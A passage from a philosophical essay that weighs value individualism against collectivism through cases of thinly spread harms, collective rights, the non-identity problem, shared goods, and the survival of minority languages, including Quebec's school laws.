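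Kahn asks what individuals should do about such harms when governments fail to prevent them. She imagines a lake into which twenty people release one chemical, thirty release a second and forty release a third. Each chemical is harmless alone, but together they produce a gas that kills six people. One of Parfit's principles implies that only the smallest group that could have prevented the deaths acts wrongly, so the twenty should hold back and the other seventy may carry on. Kahn objects that six people would still die if even one of the twenty were careless, and that it is unfair to put the whole burden on the twenty. She prefers a principle based on Nefsky's work, under which people should refrain whenever a harm may or may not happen and acts like theirs could help cause it, so all ninety should hold back. Kahn thinks people also have a longer-term duty to work towards institutions that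 can prevent these harms more reliably and share the burden fairly.

Some of these harms are what the political philosopher Iris Marion Young called structural injustices, in which ordinary social arrangements put people in an unjust position, though perhaps no one has wronged them. Young's example is Sandy, a single mother at risk of homelessness. Landlords' policies, zoning decisions, government rules and the choices of businesses and consumers contribute to her situation. Nobody has broken the law, and everyone she deals with may be reasonable and well-meaning. Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, adds that her situation is a social injustice because it predictably happens to many people.

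Sandy's case is a problem for anyone who thinks that every injustice needs a culprit, but not for value individualism, because the harm falls on individuals. Sandy and her child may lose their home, and so may the other families in the same position.

### Rights that nobody has alone

Thinly spread harms are also hard to explain in terms of individual rights. Joseph Raz held that a person has a right if one of their interests is a sufficient reason to hold others to a duty. If each person's interest is slight, nobody seems to have a right against the harm, however many people it affects.

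Raz's account of collective rights, discussed earlier as a possible threat to outsiders, was meant to solve this problem. He held that a collective right exists under three conditions. First, an interest of human beings must justify holding someone to a duty. Second, individuals must have this interest as members of a group, and it must be an interest in a public good. A public good here is available to everyone in the group, and one person's use does not diminish it for the rest. Third, the interest of any single member must not be enough to justify the duty.

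The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on group rights gives the example of a city where heavy traffic endangers pedestrians. Suppose that a network of safe walkways would reduce each pedestrian's risk of being killed by 1 in 100,000 a year. No one could expect the city to build the network for so small a benefit to one person. But if there are half a million pedestrians, the walkways would save about five lives a year, and that may well be enough to give the city a duty to build them. If so, the pedestrians together have a right that none of them has separately. Their shared interest in walking safely is enough to make them a group with this right, even if they have no committee, shared history or sense of belonging.

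Pedestrians are an easier case than the users of the website, because a thinly spread risk can lead to great harm to a few people, while no user of the website loses more than an hour. Someone who refuses to add up small complaints might still support the walkways for the sake of the five people a year who would otherwise die, even though nobody knows who they are.

We can understand such a right either as "their" right, which the members hold jointly, or as "its" right, which belongs to the group as a single entity. Peter Jones, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, calls these the collective and the corporate conception. If he is right that the collective conception works, a value individualist can accept the pedestrians' right without conceding anything to collectivism.

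Preda, in *Group rights and shared interests*, argues that the joint version does not work. Sharing an interest can't make the interest itself more important, just as a note gets louder but stays the same note when a whole orchestra plays it. If a new and weightier interest did emerge, it would belong to the group rather than the members, which is the corporate conception again. More plausibly, sharing adds weight because protecting a widely shared interest does the same kind of good many times over. But Preda says this shows only that there is a duty. Raz thinks that rights come first and explain duties, whereas here we would have to establish the duty before we could say that anybody has a right.

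Her second objection is about who holds the right. If several people jointly lift heavy furniture, each of them is needed. Similarly, if all the cyclists in a city literally held a right to cycle paths jointly, the right would presumably disappear when one of them moved away, and new cyclists would not share in it. Preda thinks it makes more sense to say each cyclist has a more basic individual right, perhaps to a fair share of public resources. When there are enough cyclists, the city can best give them their shares by building the paths.

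The objection about changing membership seems less serious than the objection about duties. Jones accepts that the holders of a joint right may change constantly, but he thinks this matters little in practice if newcomers have similar interests. When a cyclist moves away, we can say that a slightly smaller group now has a right with the same content. Preda has a stronger case when she says we don't need the joint right if individual rights and the number of people affected already explain why the city should build the paths.

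Cruft (2015) reaches a compatible conclusion in *Human Rights as Individualistically Justified*. He observes that, while resources are scarce, saving your grandfather can't by itself justify building a hospital, and he finds it unintuitive that your grandfather's human right to medical care should include a right to have one built. The needs of many people can still be a good reason to build it. So if the joint conception fails, individualists lose a way of talking about rights, but they can still explain why the city should build walkways and hospitals. Even Preda says it need not be a disadvantage if only the individual cyclists have rights, since individual rights are powerful political instruments.

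### Workers, whoever they turn out to be

People who campaign against injustice usually talk about groups such as women, workers or ethnic minorities. Lyon argues that value individualists can take this talk at face value. He agrees that individuals are the ultimate reason anything matters, but he doesn't think it follows that only individuals may count when we judge a policy or a society.

Lyon imagines labour inspectors who conclude that workers at a company called Megacorp have unjustly little power. Ahmad and Belinda work there, and Xavier, Yan and Zoe own it. The inspectors propose a law that would give workers a say in running their companies. Before it takes effect, Xavier and Yan lose their positions and become factory workers at another firm, so the law benefits them too. Lyon says this is not a mistake, because the inspectors were concerned about workers as a group. It would look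 like a mistake if they had been concerned only about Ahmad, Belinda and the other people who were workers at the time.

An individualist might reply that the inspectors were concerned about whichever individuals would turn out to be workers. Lyon says this is just what it means to be concerned about the group, and that the remaining disagreement is largely about words.

Lyon thinks a group is relevant to social justice when membership helps explain why its members do badly, and when people acting together could change this. People whose surnames begin with N to Z would not be a group in this sense, even if they happened to be poorer than the rest. We might object to their poverty, but nobody would campaign for justice for them as a group. Laws, expectations and inherited disadvantages also affect people who will join a group later or who have not yet been born. A study that measures only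 how a policy affects each current member will therefore miss some of what matters.

This is useful advice for anyone who evaluates policies, and it suggests that individualism can take more account of social life than critics sometimes suppose. But it gives groups a very modest role. Lyon mentions that if workers came to own enough of the economy, workers and owners would cease to exist as separate groups. The inspectors could welcome that, whereas someone who thinks that a people matters in itself would be more troubled by its disappearance.

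### People who would not otherwise have existed

In Lyon's story, Zoe then becomes pregnant, shortly after the law takes effect. Her daughter Mel grows up, takes a job at the factory, and hears from older colleagues how much worse things used to be. It seems obvious that Mel has benefited from the law.

But without the law, Zoe's days would have gone a little differently. She would probably have conceived at another time, from a different egg and sperm, and had a different child instead of Mel. So we can't say the law made Mel's life better than it would otherwise have been. The same goes for harms. Suppose a government uses up the country's fresh water, and people have hard lives two centuries later. Those people might not have been born under a more careful government, and if their lives are still worth living, it is difficult to say the waste made them worse off. Philosophers call this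 the non-identity problem.

The problem can also arise when many people contribute to a harm. *The Impure Non-Identity Problem* (Tomlin 2022) argues that a set of acts that affects who comes into existence can be worse for nobody, even though each act is worse for somebody. Imagine a thousand factories that pollute a region for a century. Without the factories, different people would be living there, so together they may have made no one worse off. Yet if one factory had closed, some of the same people might still have been born, with healthier lungs. This is the reverse of the torturers' case, where each person seems to do no harm but all of them together do a great deal.

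Lyon's answer draws on the philosopher Caspar Hare. A new cancer drug makes things better for cancer patients in 2039, whoever they are. Hare calls this being better *de dicto*, which means better for people under a certain description. The drug may still not make life better for Smith, who has cancer in 2039, because without the drug and its side effects on history Smith might never have become ill. In the same way, Lyon thinks, we can make things better for future workers without making any particular worker better off than they would have been.

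*Separate people have independent value* suggests a reason to doubt this. Generic Jim went wrong by caring about a role, "the worst off", instead of the people who might occupy it. Lyon can avoid this mistake if he wants every future worker to have a good life and uses the word "worker" only because he doesn't know their names, and Amy could avoid it in the same way.

A greater difficulty is that things can improve for people under a description without anyone's life improving. If doctors start classifying harmless growths as cancer, cancer patients will live longer on average, although nobody is healthier. A government could likewise raise the average income of a minority by getting its poorest members to register as something else. To see that these are not real improvements, we have to look at people's lives rather than the description. Lyon's test of whether membership explains the disadvantage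 won't always help, since the minority in the second example may pass it easily.

It may be better to give up the assumption that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone in particular. We could say that the wasteful government did something bad because the people who live later have harder lives than other people would have had in their place. This is still value individualism, because the badness consists in how well individuals live, even though we are comparing different individuals. This view leaves open whether the people with hard lives have been wronged, and many philosophers find it strange that a wrong could leave its victims no worse off.

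Value collectivists seem to have a simpler answer. A nation can survive a complete change of membership, so the same nation would have existed under either government, and the waste leaves it worse off. The nation would then have a complaint that none of its later citizens can make. But wasting the water would seem just as bad if the thirsty people two centuries later were all descended from migrants from different countries and so belonged to no nation that exists today.

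## Do goods that exist only when shared count against individualism?

Each user of the faulty tax website lost an hour, and we can describe her loss without mentioning anyone else's. We can't describe the loss of many other goods this way. When a village stops holding its dance, a villager who misses it can't say what she misses without mentioning the other dancers. If nobody can have such a good alone, a value collectivist may ask whether it belongs to individuals or to the village.

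Friendship, a team game and a convivial party are goods that exist only when shared, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts them with clean air. A footballer needs other players, and a party where one guest is cheerful and twenty are bored isn't convivial, even for the cheerful one. Clean air benefits everyone in a town at once, but each person breathes it separately, and it would do a hermit just as much good.

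It is easy to confuse these goods with others that involve many people. Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, separates how people produce a good from how they enjoy it. Clean air takes many people to produce in a smoggy city and nobody in a remote valley, but it is equally good to breathe in both places. A street lamp benefits everyone who passes, but it can also benefit one person walking home alone. The party is different because other people's joining in is part of what each guest enjoys. Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, defines such goods by the joint activity that makes them up. Friends who talk and help each other don't produce a friendship the way a power station produces electricity, because the talking and helping are at least part of what the friendship is.

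### Taylor's argument

The philosopher Charles Taylor made the best-known argument from such goods in "Irreducibly Social Goods", an essay in *Philosophical Arguments* (1995). He argued against welfarism, the view that we should judge actions and institutions by what they do for the well-being of individuals. Rothfork, in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995) Notes, Questions & Answers*, lists three assumptions that Taylor finds behind welfarism. The first is that we should judge what we do by its consequences. The second is atomism, the view that society consists only of individuals. The third is that whatever is good must ultimately be good as some individual's possession.

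Taylor grants that this fits some goods well, including national defence. Defence protects everybody or nobody, it may demand terrible sacrifices, and people may take pride in it. Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, explains that Taylor still calls it "decomposable" because its value is the sum of each citizen's safety.

Taylor then distinguishes plain events from meaning events. A toothache is a plain event, which could happen to someone who had no words for it. A thought is a meaning event, which can be the thought it is only against a background of shared meanings. Before there was chess, for example, nobody could think that a bishop was pinned. Taylor contrasts this with neolithic villagers being unable to build pyramids because they had too few workers. We can imagine a way round that shortage, but not a way to think that a bishop is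 pinned in a world without chess.

He compares a culture to a language, borrowing the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between *parole*, the things people say, and *langue*, the language system they use to say them. A language survives only because people speak it, but we can't treat it as the sum of everything they say, because each remark already depends on the language for its meaning.

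Many experiences are good because of what they mean to us, and we can have them only within a culture that has developed those meanings. Taylor thinks it would be confused for a welfarist to reply that the culture is then useful as a means to the experiences. A dam is a means to water, and a town that finds a spring can do without the dam. But we can't describe the satisfaction of playing a fugue well and then look for a way to get it that doesn't involve music. If such experiences are worth having, Taylor concludes, the cultures that make them possible are worth fostering "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves".

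Taylor also has in mind goods that people must understand in common. He distinguishes these goods, which are valuable for us, from things that are valuable for me and for you separately. Two people who secretly like each other are not yet friends, because friendship is something both people know they have. Citizens who govern themselves share a dignity that none of them could have as the only citizen.

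Keba objects that stopping at culture is arbitrary. If we must value whatever makes human action possible, we should also value the natural facts that make culture possible. People in different cultures may see death as a release, a defeat or something as ordinary as falling leaves, but they are all interpreting the same biological event, which limits how they can see it. They could not, for example, think of death as salty.

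This is a good objection if Taylor's point is that a culture is good because action requires it. Action also requires oxygen, but few people value oxygen for its own sake. The fugue example suggests a better version of the argument. The musical tradition is part of the pianist's achievement, while oxygen only keeps her alive. So Taylor seems right that a culture can be more than a means, because it can be part of the good things people do, but this doesn't settle who benefits. Someone can love fugues without regarding them as just a means to pleasure, and still think they would be worth nothing if nobody could ever write, play or hear one.

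Some individualists concede less. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that each of us ultimately knows every good alone, because we consume goods individually even when we are together. This treats the party as if each guest were enjoying something separate. As Keba points out, it also fails to answer Taylor, who accepts that goods are good for individuals and denies only that we can understand all of them by studying individuals in isolation.

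Taylor did not think his account of shared goods settled how much weight to give to individual rights. In *Arguing from Identity*, Sadian (2009) explains that Taylor separates the dispute between atomists and holists about how to understand society from the dispute between individualists and collectivists about what to favour in politics. On Taylor's view, a holist can give priority to individual rights and an atomist to collective goals. But Sadian says that for holists, shared goods "necessarily belong to a group", because they would not be what they are if people didn't share them. A value individualist can accept this if it means that several people have the good together, but a value collectivist needs it to mean that the good is good for the group itself, as something distinct from those people.

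### From a shared good to a group's right

In a 1988 article on rights to public goods, the legal philosopher Denise Réaume argued that if anyone has a right to a good that exists only when shared, it must be a group. She called these goods "participatory goods", and her examples include living in a cultured society, sharing a language and belonging to a religious community. By contrast, she thought individuals can have a right to clean air, so a factory owner who fills a town with smoke may wrong each resident. A violinist may have her own right not to be stopped from joining in, but the right to have the orchestra play as an orchestra belongs to the orchestra.

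Réaume holds that a linguistic minority has rights against outsiders, who must not interfere with its use of its language and may have to provide arrangements that allow that use to continue. On her view the minority has no right that reluctant people speak the language, and she did not mean that groups may force their members to take part.

International declarations in the 1980s recognised rights to peace and to development. In *Can communal goods be human rights?*, Waldron (1987) asked whether individuals could hold such rights. As Marmor presents Waldron's argument, an individual's interest can ground a right only if it is important enough "considered on its own". But communal goods, such as fraternity or the conviviality of a party, have worth only to the members of a group considered together. Waldron concluded that individuals can't have rights to them.

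Marmor replies that a good I can't enjoy alone may still be good for me, considered on my own. "Considered on my own" can refer to the interest I would have if I were by myself, or to the interest I have among other people, counted separately from theirs. Someone alone on an island has no interest in a village dance held without her, but a lonely newcomer to the village may have a very strong interest in it. Waldron's claim about rights is plausible if we count each person's interest separately, but his claim about communal goods shows only that a person in isolation couldn't enjoy them.

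Réaume had another argument, which does not depend on this ambiguity. According to Goemans's *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*, she holds that an individual's interest in a participatory good can't be strong enough to ground a right to the core of it. A right to the good itself, and not merely to a chance of it, would be a right to other people's participation. It is hard to believe that one woman's wish to speak her native language could oblige her neighbours to speak it with her.

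Morauta, who first published his criticism of Réaume in 2002, agrees that nobody is likely to have this right to conversation, but he sees no reason to think every shared good is the same. He imagines Stephen, a trumpeter in a jazz trio, who is exhausted after weeks of late nights and would have to play a borrowed instrument. Stephen turns up for an improvisation session only because he has obligations to the other two and to his record label. The session is a success, and the three respond to one another as freely as always. Improvising together is a participatory good, and Morauta thinks that in suitable circumstances each of the others could have a right that Stephen play.

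The example also counts against Réaume's suggestion that shared goods require willing participation, which nobody can owe as a duty. This may be true of friendship, but the trio can still make its music when Stephen is reluctant. Morauta adds that if the suggestion were true of all shared goods, groups couldn't have a right to them either, since a group's right would also require somebody to have this impossible duty.

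Marmor thinks such duties are possible but usually wrong. To provide someone with a flourishing culture, other people would have to share the values that make it flourish, and in a free society people should decide for themselves what to value. His objection applies equally to a group that claims a right to its members' devotion. He accepts that individuals have other rights once a shared good exists, such as a right not to be excluded from it in a humiliating way or, in a democracy, a right to an equal share of political power. Morauta similarly describes conditional rights to take part if others choose to, such as a man's right to marry, which doesn't require anyone to marry him.

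The Stanford Encyclopedia answers Morauta on behalf of group rights. It grants that one person could logically have a right that others speak his language with him whenever he insists, but objects that this would make people unequal. If one man alone had a right that his nation be self-determining, his fellow citizens would govern themselves because he was entitled to it, not because they were. He would have a right over their lives that they lacked. We tend to assume that rights to shared goods must be group rights because we take for granted that nobody is superior to others in this way.

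This is a good reason to reject a lone right-holder in the case of a nation, but it doesn't apply to the trio, where each musician can have the same right against the other two. It also gives a value collectivist little help. The arrangement is unfair to the other citizens, but we can correct that by saying that all the citizens hold the right jointly, as the pedestrians did with their right to safe walkways, without supposing that the nation was treated unfairly too.

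### Raz's middle position

Raz thought that all value depends on human life, but that shared goods can still be valuable in themselves. He distinguished goods that are public because of circumstances, such as clean air, which a company with suitable equipment could sell by the bottle, from goods that are public by their nature, such as a society's tolerance, which no company could divide up and supply only to people who pay. Kolliniati (2020), in *Human rights and collective goods*, explains that Raz calls goods of the second kind collective goods and regards them as intrinsically valuable. Raz counts something as intrinsically valuable if it is good by itself or is part of something good, as art can be part of a good life.

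On this account, tolerance does more than reduce the number of fights. Living among people who respect one another is one way a life can be good, even for someone nobody would have attacked anyway. Shared goods also supply some of the options that Raz thought autonomy requires. For example, no one can decide to become a referee in a society without organised games, however free she is from interference.

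Kolliniati thinks this takes Raz beyond individualism. She argues that, for him, rights exist mainly to preserve collective goods, and individual interests have only instrumental value in justifying those rights. She contrasts this with Scanlon's reading, in which Raz justifies rights by individuals' interests in preserving collective goods.

Scanlon's reading is easier to reconcile with Raz's humanistic principle. Kolliniati is right that a right may protect something far more important than the right-holder's own interest. But other people's interests can explain the additional importance, as they do with a journalist's right to protect her sources. Kolliniati also says that Raz would not allow anyone to sacrifice people for a collective good, which is what we would expect if the good matters as part of people's lives. A tolerant society can then be good in itself, at least in the looser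 sense of that phrase, without being a separate being whose good we have to consider.

### Several people or one more?

Suppose four amateurs meet each week to play string quartets. Each gains 10 units of well-being from an evening's playing, so the evening is worth 40 in total. None of them would gain anything from playing a single part alone, so adding up their separate gains from playing alone gives zero. If any one player stayed at home, all four would miss the quartet and 40 units would be lost. Adding up that loss for each of the four players gives 160, four times what the evening is worth.

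We can therefore break down the good of the quartet only into goods that the players have together. That is enough for a value individualist, since she says that what matters is how people's lives go, not how they would go in isolation. Her strongest argument is that there seems to be no need to count the group as a further beneficiary. If two old friends quarrel and never speak again, we feel sorry for both of them, and it would be odd to feel sorry for the pair as well. Marmor similarly says that conviviality is a property of the party, since no guest can be convivial in that sense alone, but that it is good for the guests and not for the party.

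This is harder than the numbers make it look, because a collectivist can ask where each player's 10 units came from. Part of what Ann enjoys is that Ben is enjoying himself, and vice versa. To explain how good the evening is for Ann, we have to mention how good it is for Ben, and to explain that, we have to return to Ann. If neither person's good can be explained first, perhaps the good of the whole comes first, and Ann and Ben each have a share in it. I think this is the best argument from shared goods to value collectivism, because it doesn't confuse enjoying something alone with having an interest in it.

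Goods that exist only when shared do refute one kind of individualism. McTaggart thought that when two people love each other, all the value lies in their separate states of mind. But if Ann's family paid an actor, Ben, to be her friend and she never found out, her state of mind might be the same as in a real friendship, and most of us would still think that her life was missing something. If we are right, what is good in a person's life can depend on other people in ways that no description of her mind alone would capture.

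The argument doesn't show that a group benefits, though. Two playing cards can lean against each other so that neither would stand up alone. To explain why one is standing we have to mention the other, but there are still only two cards. Similarly, Ann's good and Ben's good may depend on each other without being anyone else's good. We could call the cards a structure and the friends a pair, and both would exist, but we would need a further reason to think the pair can be well or badly off in a way that matters for its own sake.

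Organised groups may seem to supply such a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a football club whose aim is to win matches. If I am playing badly, it is in the club's interest to drop me from the team. I share this interest as a member, although I would personally much rather play. The club's interest comes first and explains my interest as a member, whereas the guests have a direct interest in conviviality. The club also keeps its aim when its players change, so we can't simply equate its interest with the combined interests of its current members.

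But something can have an interest of this kind without mattering in itself. Suppose a forgotten trust fund pays for the club forever. The stands are empty, the players are bored and come only for their wages, and no one looks up the results. A win would still serve the club's aim, yet it is hard to see why anyone should be glad of it. The collectivist may object that this club has lost everything that made it worth caring about. But that was the shared good, which cannot exist unless people enjoy it. For the same reason, no shared good could benefit a group without benefiting any of its members.

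## Is the loss of a culture or language a loss to anyone but its members?

A language is a shared good, so once its last speakers have given it up, it isn't obvious that anyone is left to suffer the loss. Yet many people grieve for languages whose speakers gave them up willingly, and some think the loss is more than a loss to those speakers.

A group can end because its members marry out, move to the city or bring up their children in another language. It is harder to identify victims in these cases than when a group ends in a massacre, because everyone may still be alive, and some may be better off than before.

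Michael McDonald's example of minority schoolchildren who would do better by assimilating is a case of this gentler kind. *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights* quotes the passage, in which he answers the claim that minority-language education benefits the individuals who "sit in the classroom".

Imagine a valley with 600 adult speakers and a school with 30 children. The school can teach in the valley's language or in the national one. The children would be better off with the national language, even counting what they would miss, such as their grandparents' jokes. Each child would gain 10 units of well-being, 300 in all, but each adult would lose 1 unit, 600 in all. An individualist who adds up gains and losses will therefore want the school to keep the valley's language, even though this is worse for every child. This conclusion doesn't assume that the community has any interests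 beyond those of the people in it.

Now suppose each adult would lose only a quarter of a unit, or 150 units in total. The national language then comes out ahead, both in total and when we compare people one by one. Anyone who still thinks the valley's language has the better claim must identify someone else who would lose.

Later generations may also lose something when the valley's language disappears. Children born there eighty years from now may be sorry that they can't read their great-grandmothers' letters, and linguists elsewhere may be sorry too. But the children will have a language in which to joke, sing and quarrel, and these losses seem small beside that gain. The non-identity problem also arises, since many of those children would not have been born if the valley had kept its language.

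Whether anyone has been wronged is a further question. If the parents freely choose the national language, the older speakers are unlucky, like a café owner whose customers come to prefer tea. If a ministry imposes the national language on unwilling parents, it probably wrongs them, even if it is right about what would be good for their children. A less obvious possibility is that the ministry leaves the school alone, but the region's courts, hospitals and large employers operate only in the national language. The children would then do better by assimilating because other people have arranged things that way. McDonald's example doesn't specify why the children would do better, and the reason matters a great deal to whether anyone has a complaint.

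### Kymlicka's case for protecting cultures

The political philosopher Will Kymlicka defends minority cultures on individualist grounds. He begins with the liberal idea that people should be free to decide how to live and to change their minds. But people don't invent all the ways of life they choose among. A girl can decide to become a midwife, a nun or a folk singer only if she knows such lives exist and understands why people have thought them worth living. She learns this from a culture, largely through its language. So to be free, people need a culture secure enough to offer them good options.

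Members of a majority usually get this without effort, since the schools and courts already use their language. Members of a minority, who did not choose to be born into it, may have to spend time and money to keep what the majority has for free. Kymlicka concludes that equality can justify special rights for them, such as public schooling in their own language. Newman describes these rights as a defence against outsiders that lets minority cultures continue to support their members' autonomy.

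Kymlicka doesn't want to preserve a culture as it happens to be. In the 1960s, many French-speaking Quebeckers stopped living by the teaching of the Catholic Church. On his view this greatly changed the character of their culture but did not deprive them of it, because they made the change themselves and still had a French-speaking society in which to make their choices.

*Uncertain theoretical foundations of cultural rights* (2016) explains that Will Kymlicka's first book on the subject, *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), argued that most people's self-respect depends on their cultural membership. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he relied less on self-respect and focused more on large groups with their own languages. According to the same article, these revisions were necessary but made the argument less satisfying as theory.

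The argument about options works better for the valley's adults than for its children. A man of 55 who has only ever worked, courted and prayed in the valley's language will have far fewer good options if that language disappears. But children who grow up speaking the national language will have all the options of the national culture, which are probably more numerous than the valley's. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* adds that people can fully evaluate their own values only if they can compare them with those of other cultures. That is a reason for the children to learn about more than one culture, but not a reason for any particular culture to be their own.

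The political theorist Alan Patten notes that it seems obvious to some liberals that treating people as equals means ensuring that their cultures survive and succeed equally. Kymlicka's reasons support only a weaker requirement, that every child have a secure culture, and the children in the valley will have one whichever language the school chooses.

### Belonging and self-respect

The philosophers Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, give a fuller account of what people gain from membership in what they call encompassing groups. The culture of such a group affects many parts of life, from cooking and architecture to work and marriage, and membership is one of the main ways people identify themselves and each other. Nations and tribes are usually encompassing groups, and so are some religious groups and social classes. Novel readers are not, at least in most countries,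 because they share little else and may not recognise one another as fellow members.

People belong to an encompassing group because of who they are. Margalit and Raz observe that being a good Irishman is an achievement but being an Irishman isn't. A man who has lost his job and his marriage is still Irish, and that may comfort him. But if he lives where people despise the Irish, being Irish may also hurt him. His self-respect depends partly on how others regard his group, so he has reason to want them to respect it.

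Margalit and Raz do not think we can reduce a group's interests to those of its members. An American moon landing might increase the world's admiration for the United States, which is in the country's interest, without making any American better off. But they hold that the moral importance of a group's interests depends on their value to individuals. They conclude that the size of the group matters, and that the case for protecting a culture may disappear if the culture depends on exploiting or persecuting people.

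Their account helps explain why the decline of a language can be so painful. They say that people can acquire a new culture, but only slowly, and rarely completely. The last fifty speakers in the valley may have learnt enough of the national language to shop and see a doctor but still feel like foreigners where they were born. They will feel worse if their neighbours also find their accents funny.

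But this harm is temporary. Once everyone in the valley feels at home in the national culture, nobody's self-respect will depend on the old one. To prevent the harm, a government could hire nurses who speak the old language, pay for radio programmes and use the old place names on road signs. It would not need to ask any child to keep the language going. Many people who want to save languages would not be satisfied with this policy, which suggests that they care about something besides the last speakers.

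### Mixed cultures and changing groups

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron denied that people need a single culture of their own. He agreed that our options get their meaning from cultures, but pointed out that different options can get it from different cultures. A woman in Glasgow might cook from her Sicilian grandmother's recipes, practise yoga, read Russian novels and play in a samba band. She doesn't have to be Indian, Russian or Brazilian to do these things well, and her life need not be confused or shallow. Metcalfe (2000), in *Are Cultural Rights Human Rights?*, takes a similar cosmopolitan view, that our interest is in culture generally rather than in any particular culture.

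Waldron's argument shows that a good life doesn't require an intact culture. But the woman in Glasgow grew up with her mixture. A shepherd of 70 who speaks only the valley's language can't easily exchange it for yoga and Russian novels, so the argument doesn't weaken his claim. Another worry, which has some merit, is that people can borrow from many cultures only while others continue to live in them. Mixing also creates new things, though, such as samba, which grew out of African and European music.

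Kukathas (1992), in *Are there any Cultural Rights?*, objects to the idea that cultural groups are fixed entities that exist independently of the laws protecting them. Groups form, merge and split, often in response to the law itself. He regards them as associations of individuals that change with their members' interests and circumstances, and he would give them no special rights. Freedom of association already protects people who want to keep up a way of life together, and freedom to leave protects those who don't. On this view, no one wrongs the valley community when its young people gradually leave.

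Languages differ from chess clubs in at least two relevant ways. Children don't choose to join a language community, and they can't leave it until they have learnt another language. And each person who stops speaking a language makes it less useful to the rest. The people who most want to keep speaking it may therefore soon have few others to speak it with, although nobody has interfered with their freedom to associate. Kukathas can accept that this is a real loss to them, but it is harder to argue that it gives them a right to have the others stay.

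### Survival as a goal

Charles Taylor thinks these arguments miss what many minorities want. His example in *The Politics of Recognition* (1994) is French-speaking Quebec. Quebec's governments wanted to keep French available to anyone who might wish to use it, as a government might preserve clean air or parkland, but they also wanted to ensure that people in future would wish to use it. Because their policies "actively seek to create members of the community", he argues, we can't think of them as just a service to people who already exist.

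Taylor contrasts two kinds of liberalism. In the first, which he associates with Ronald Dworkin, the state must treat citizens fairly and take no position on what makes a life good. A state that promotes French culture breaks this rule, because it sides with citizens who want to remain true to their ancestors' culture against those who would rather go their own way. Taylor prefers a liberalism that lets a society pursue a shared idea of the good life, as long as it respects people who disagree and never infringes fundamental liberties such as free speech and the free practice of religion. Such a society may restrict less important freedoms, such as the choice of language on a shop sign, if it has a strong reason.

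None of this requires value collectivism. People can care about what happens after they die, and an individualist can count this among their interests. *Cultural Success* cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's observation that someone attached to a project is generally committed to the idea that it should flourish and last. It also distinguishes a right to a culture's success from a right that only aims at that success. A right to French-language schools might be the second kind. Quebeckers would then have received everything they had a right to if the schools were good, even if their grandchildren chose to speak English.

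Kwame Anthony Appiah agreed with Taylor that a state may sometimes give up strict neutrality for a collective goal, but he did not accept the indefinite survival of a culture as such a goal. According to the introduction to *Multiculturalism*, the volume containing both men's essays, Appiah was concerned about individual autonomy. Collective identities come with ideas about how a proper member behaves, so a state that guarantees an identity's survival for all time is planning how people not yet born will live. Jürgen Habermas made a similar complaint, according to Taghavi (2010), in *Taylor*.

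This objection seems to go too far if it applies to teaching French to six-year-olds. Nobody chooses a first language, and an English school creates members of a community just as surely as a French one does. The objection is more convincing when the state makes it difficult for people to choose differently once they are old enough. It is most convincing against the word "indefinite". If I plant an oak wood, my wish for it to last may give my grandchildren a good reason to think before felling it, but it hardly gives their own grandchildren a reason to spend their lives looking after it.

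Taylor's deeper argument is that we become who we are only by talking with others in a shared language. Taghavi accepts this but denies that it supports a politics of cultural survival. Liberals can agree that everyone needs a community to grow up in, and can want their own society to last, without trying to keep it distinct from others. In the valley, the children will have plenty of people to talk to in the national language. So Taylor's argument shows that they need a culture, but not that anything would be wrong if their culture were different from their grandparents'.

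### Jovanović's value collectivism

Miodrag Jovanović goes beyond all these writers. In *Collective Rights: A Legal Theory* (2012), he begins with the rights that constitutions and treaties already give to peoples and minorities, and concludes that value collectivism is the moral outlook that makes the best sense of them. His central argument, in a passage that Newman quotes, is that value collectivism provides "a more coherent grounding" for the rights of groups, such as Indigenous peoples, that do not organise themselves around individual autonomy and tolerance. Kymlicka defends cultures because they support autonomy, and it is not clear how far this defence applies to a group that doesn't value autonomy very highly.

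Newman doubts that Indigenous peoples are the obvious example of intolerance, but he takes the challenge seriously. He suggests treating a group's interest as its common good, meaning whatever makes it viable and reasonable for the members to continue their life together. If autonomy is one important interest among several, the common good may sometimes justify limits on what a member may do. People who give autonomy more weight will reject such limits even when a value collectivist defends them. Newman therefore sees no clear advantage in value collectivism.

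This is a convincing answer to the argument from existing law. The laws that Jovanović discusses protect groups that their members care a great deal about, and we can explain these laws just as well by supposing that groups matter because of their members. Even if value collectivism explained the laws better, the legislators could have been mistaken about what matters.

But a theory may still be true even if we don't need it to explain certain rights. The two views disagree about the valley if the language's survival would benefit nobody, now or later. On Newman's account the community would then have no claim, since a group must ultimately serve its members. Jovanović could say that it still had one, but his examples give us little reason to agree, because they are about peoples and minorities whose members plainly benefit from the group's survival.

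### A mother in Montreal

So far the valley's parents have been free to choose. Quebec's language laws show what may happen when a group's government makes the choice. As Taylor summarised them, the laws barred French speakers and immigrants from sending their children to English-language schools, but allowed English-speaking Canadians to do so. Suppose Claire, a French speaker in Montreal, wants to send her daughter to an English-language school because she thinks it will lead to a better job. She is not allowed to, though her English-speaking neighbour from Toronto may send his son there.

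Kymlicka distinguishes external protections from internal restrictions. External protections defend a group against the decisions of outsiders, as when a minority gets public money for its schools or a guaranteed share of seats in parliament. Internal restrictions limit what the group's own members may do, usually to keep them from abandoning its ways. Kymlicka accepts many external protections and rejects most internal restrictions. Since he thinks cultures deserve protection because they support people's autonomy, he can't easily allow a group to protect its culture by taking that autonomy away.

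The school law looks like an internal restriction when we consider its effect on Claire, but its supporters could also describe it as a protection against the pressure of English, the language of most of the continent. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, criticises Kymlicka for giving intentions so much importance here. On her reading, he rules out policies that deliberately restrict members' rights but too readily excuses those that restrict them as a predictable side effect. Claire can't send her daughter to the school she prefers, whatever the legislators intended.

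It is also unclear how to classify immigrants. When a family moves from Lisbon to Montreal, the law treats their children as future French speakers, though nobody would yet call them members of the group. Newman points out that the distinction between insiders and outsiders can't settle disputes about who is an insider.

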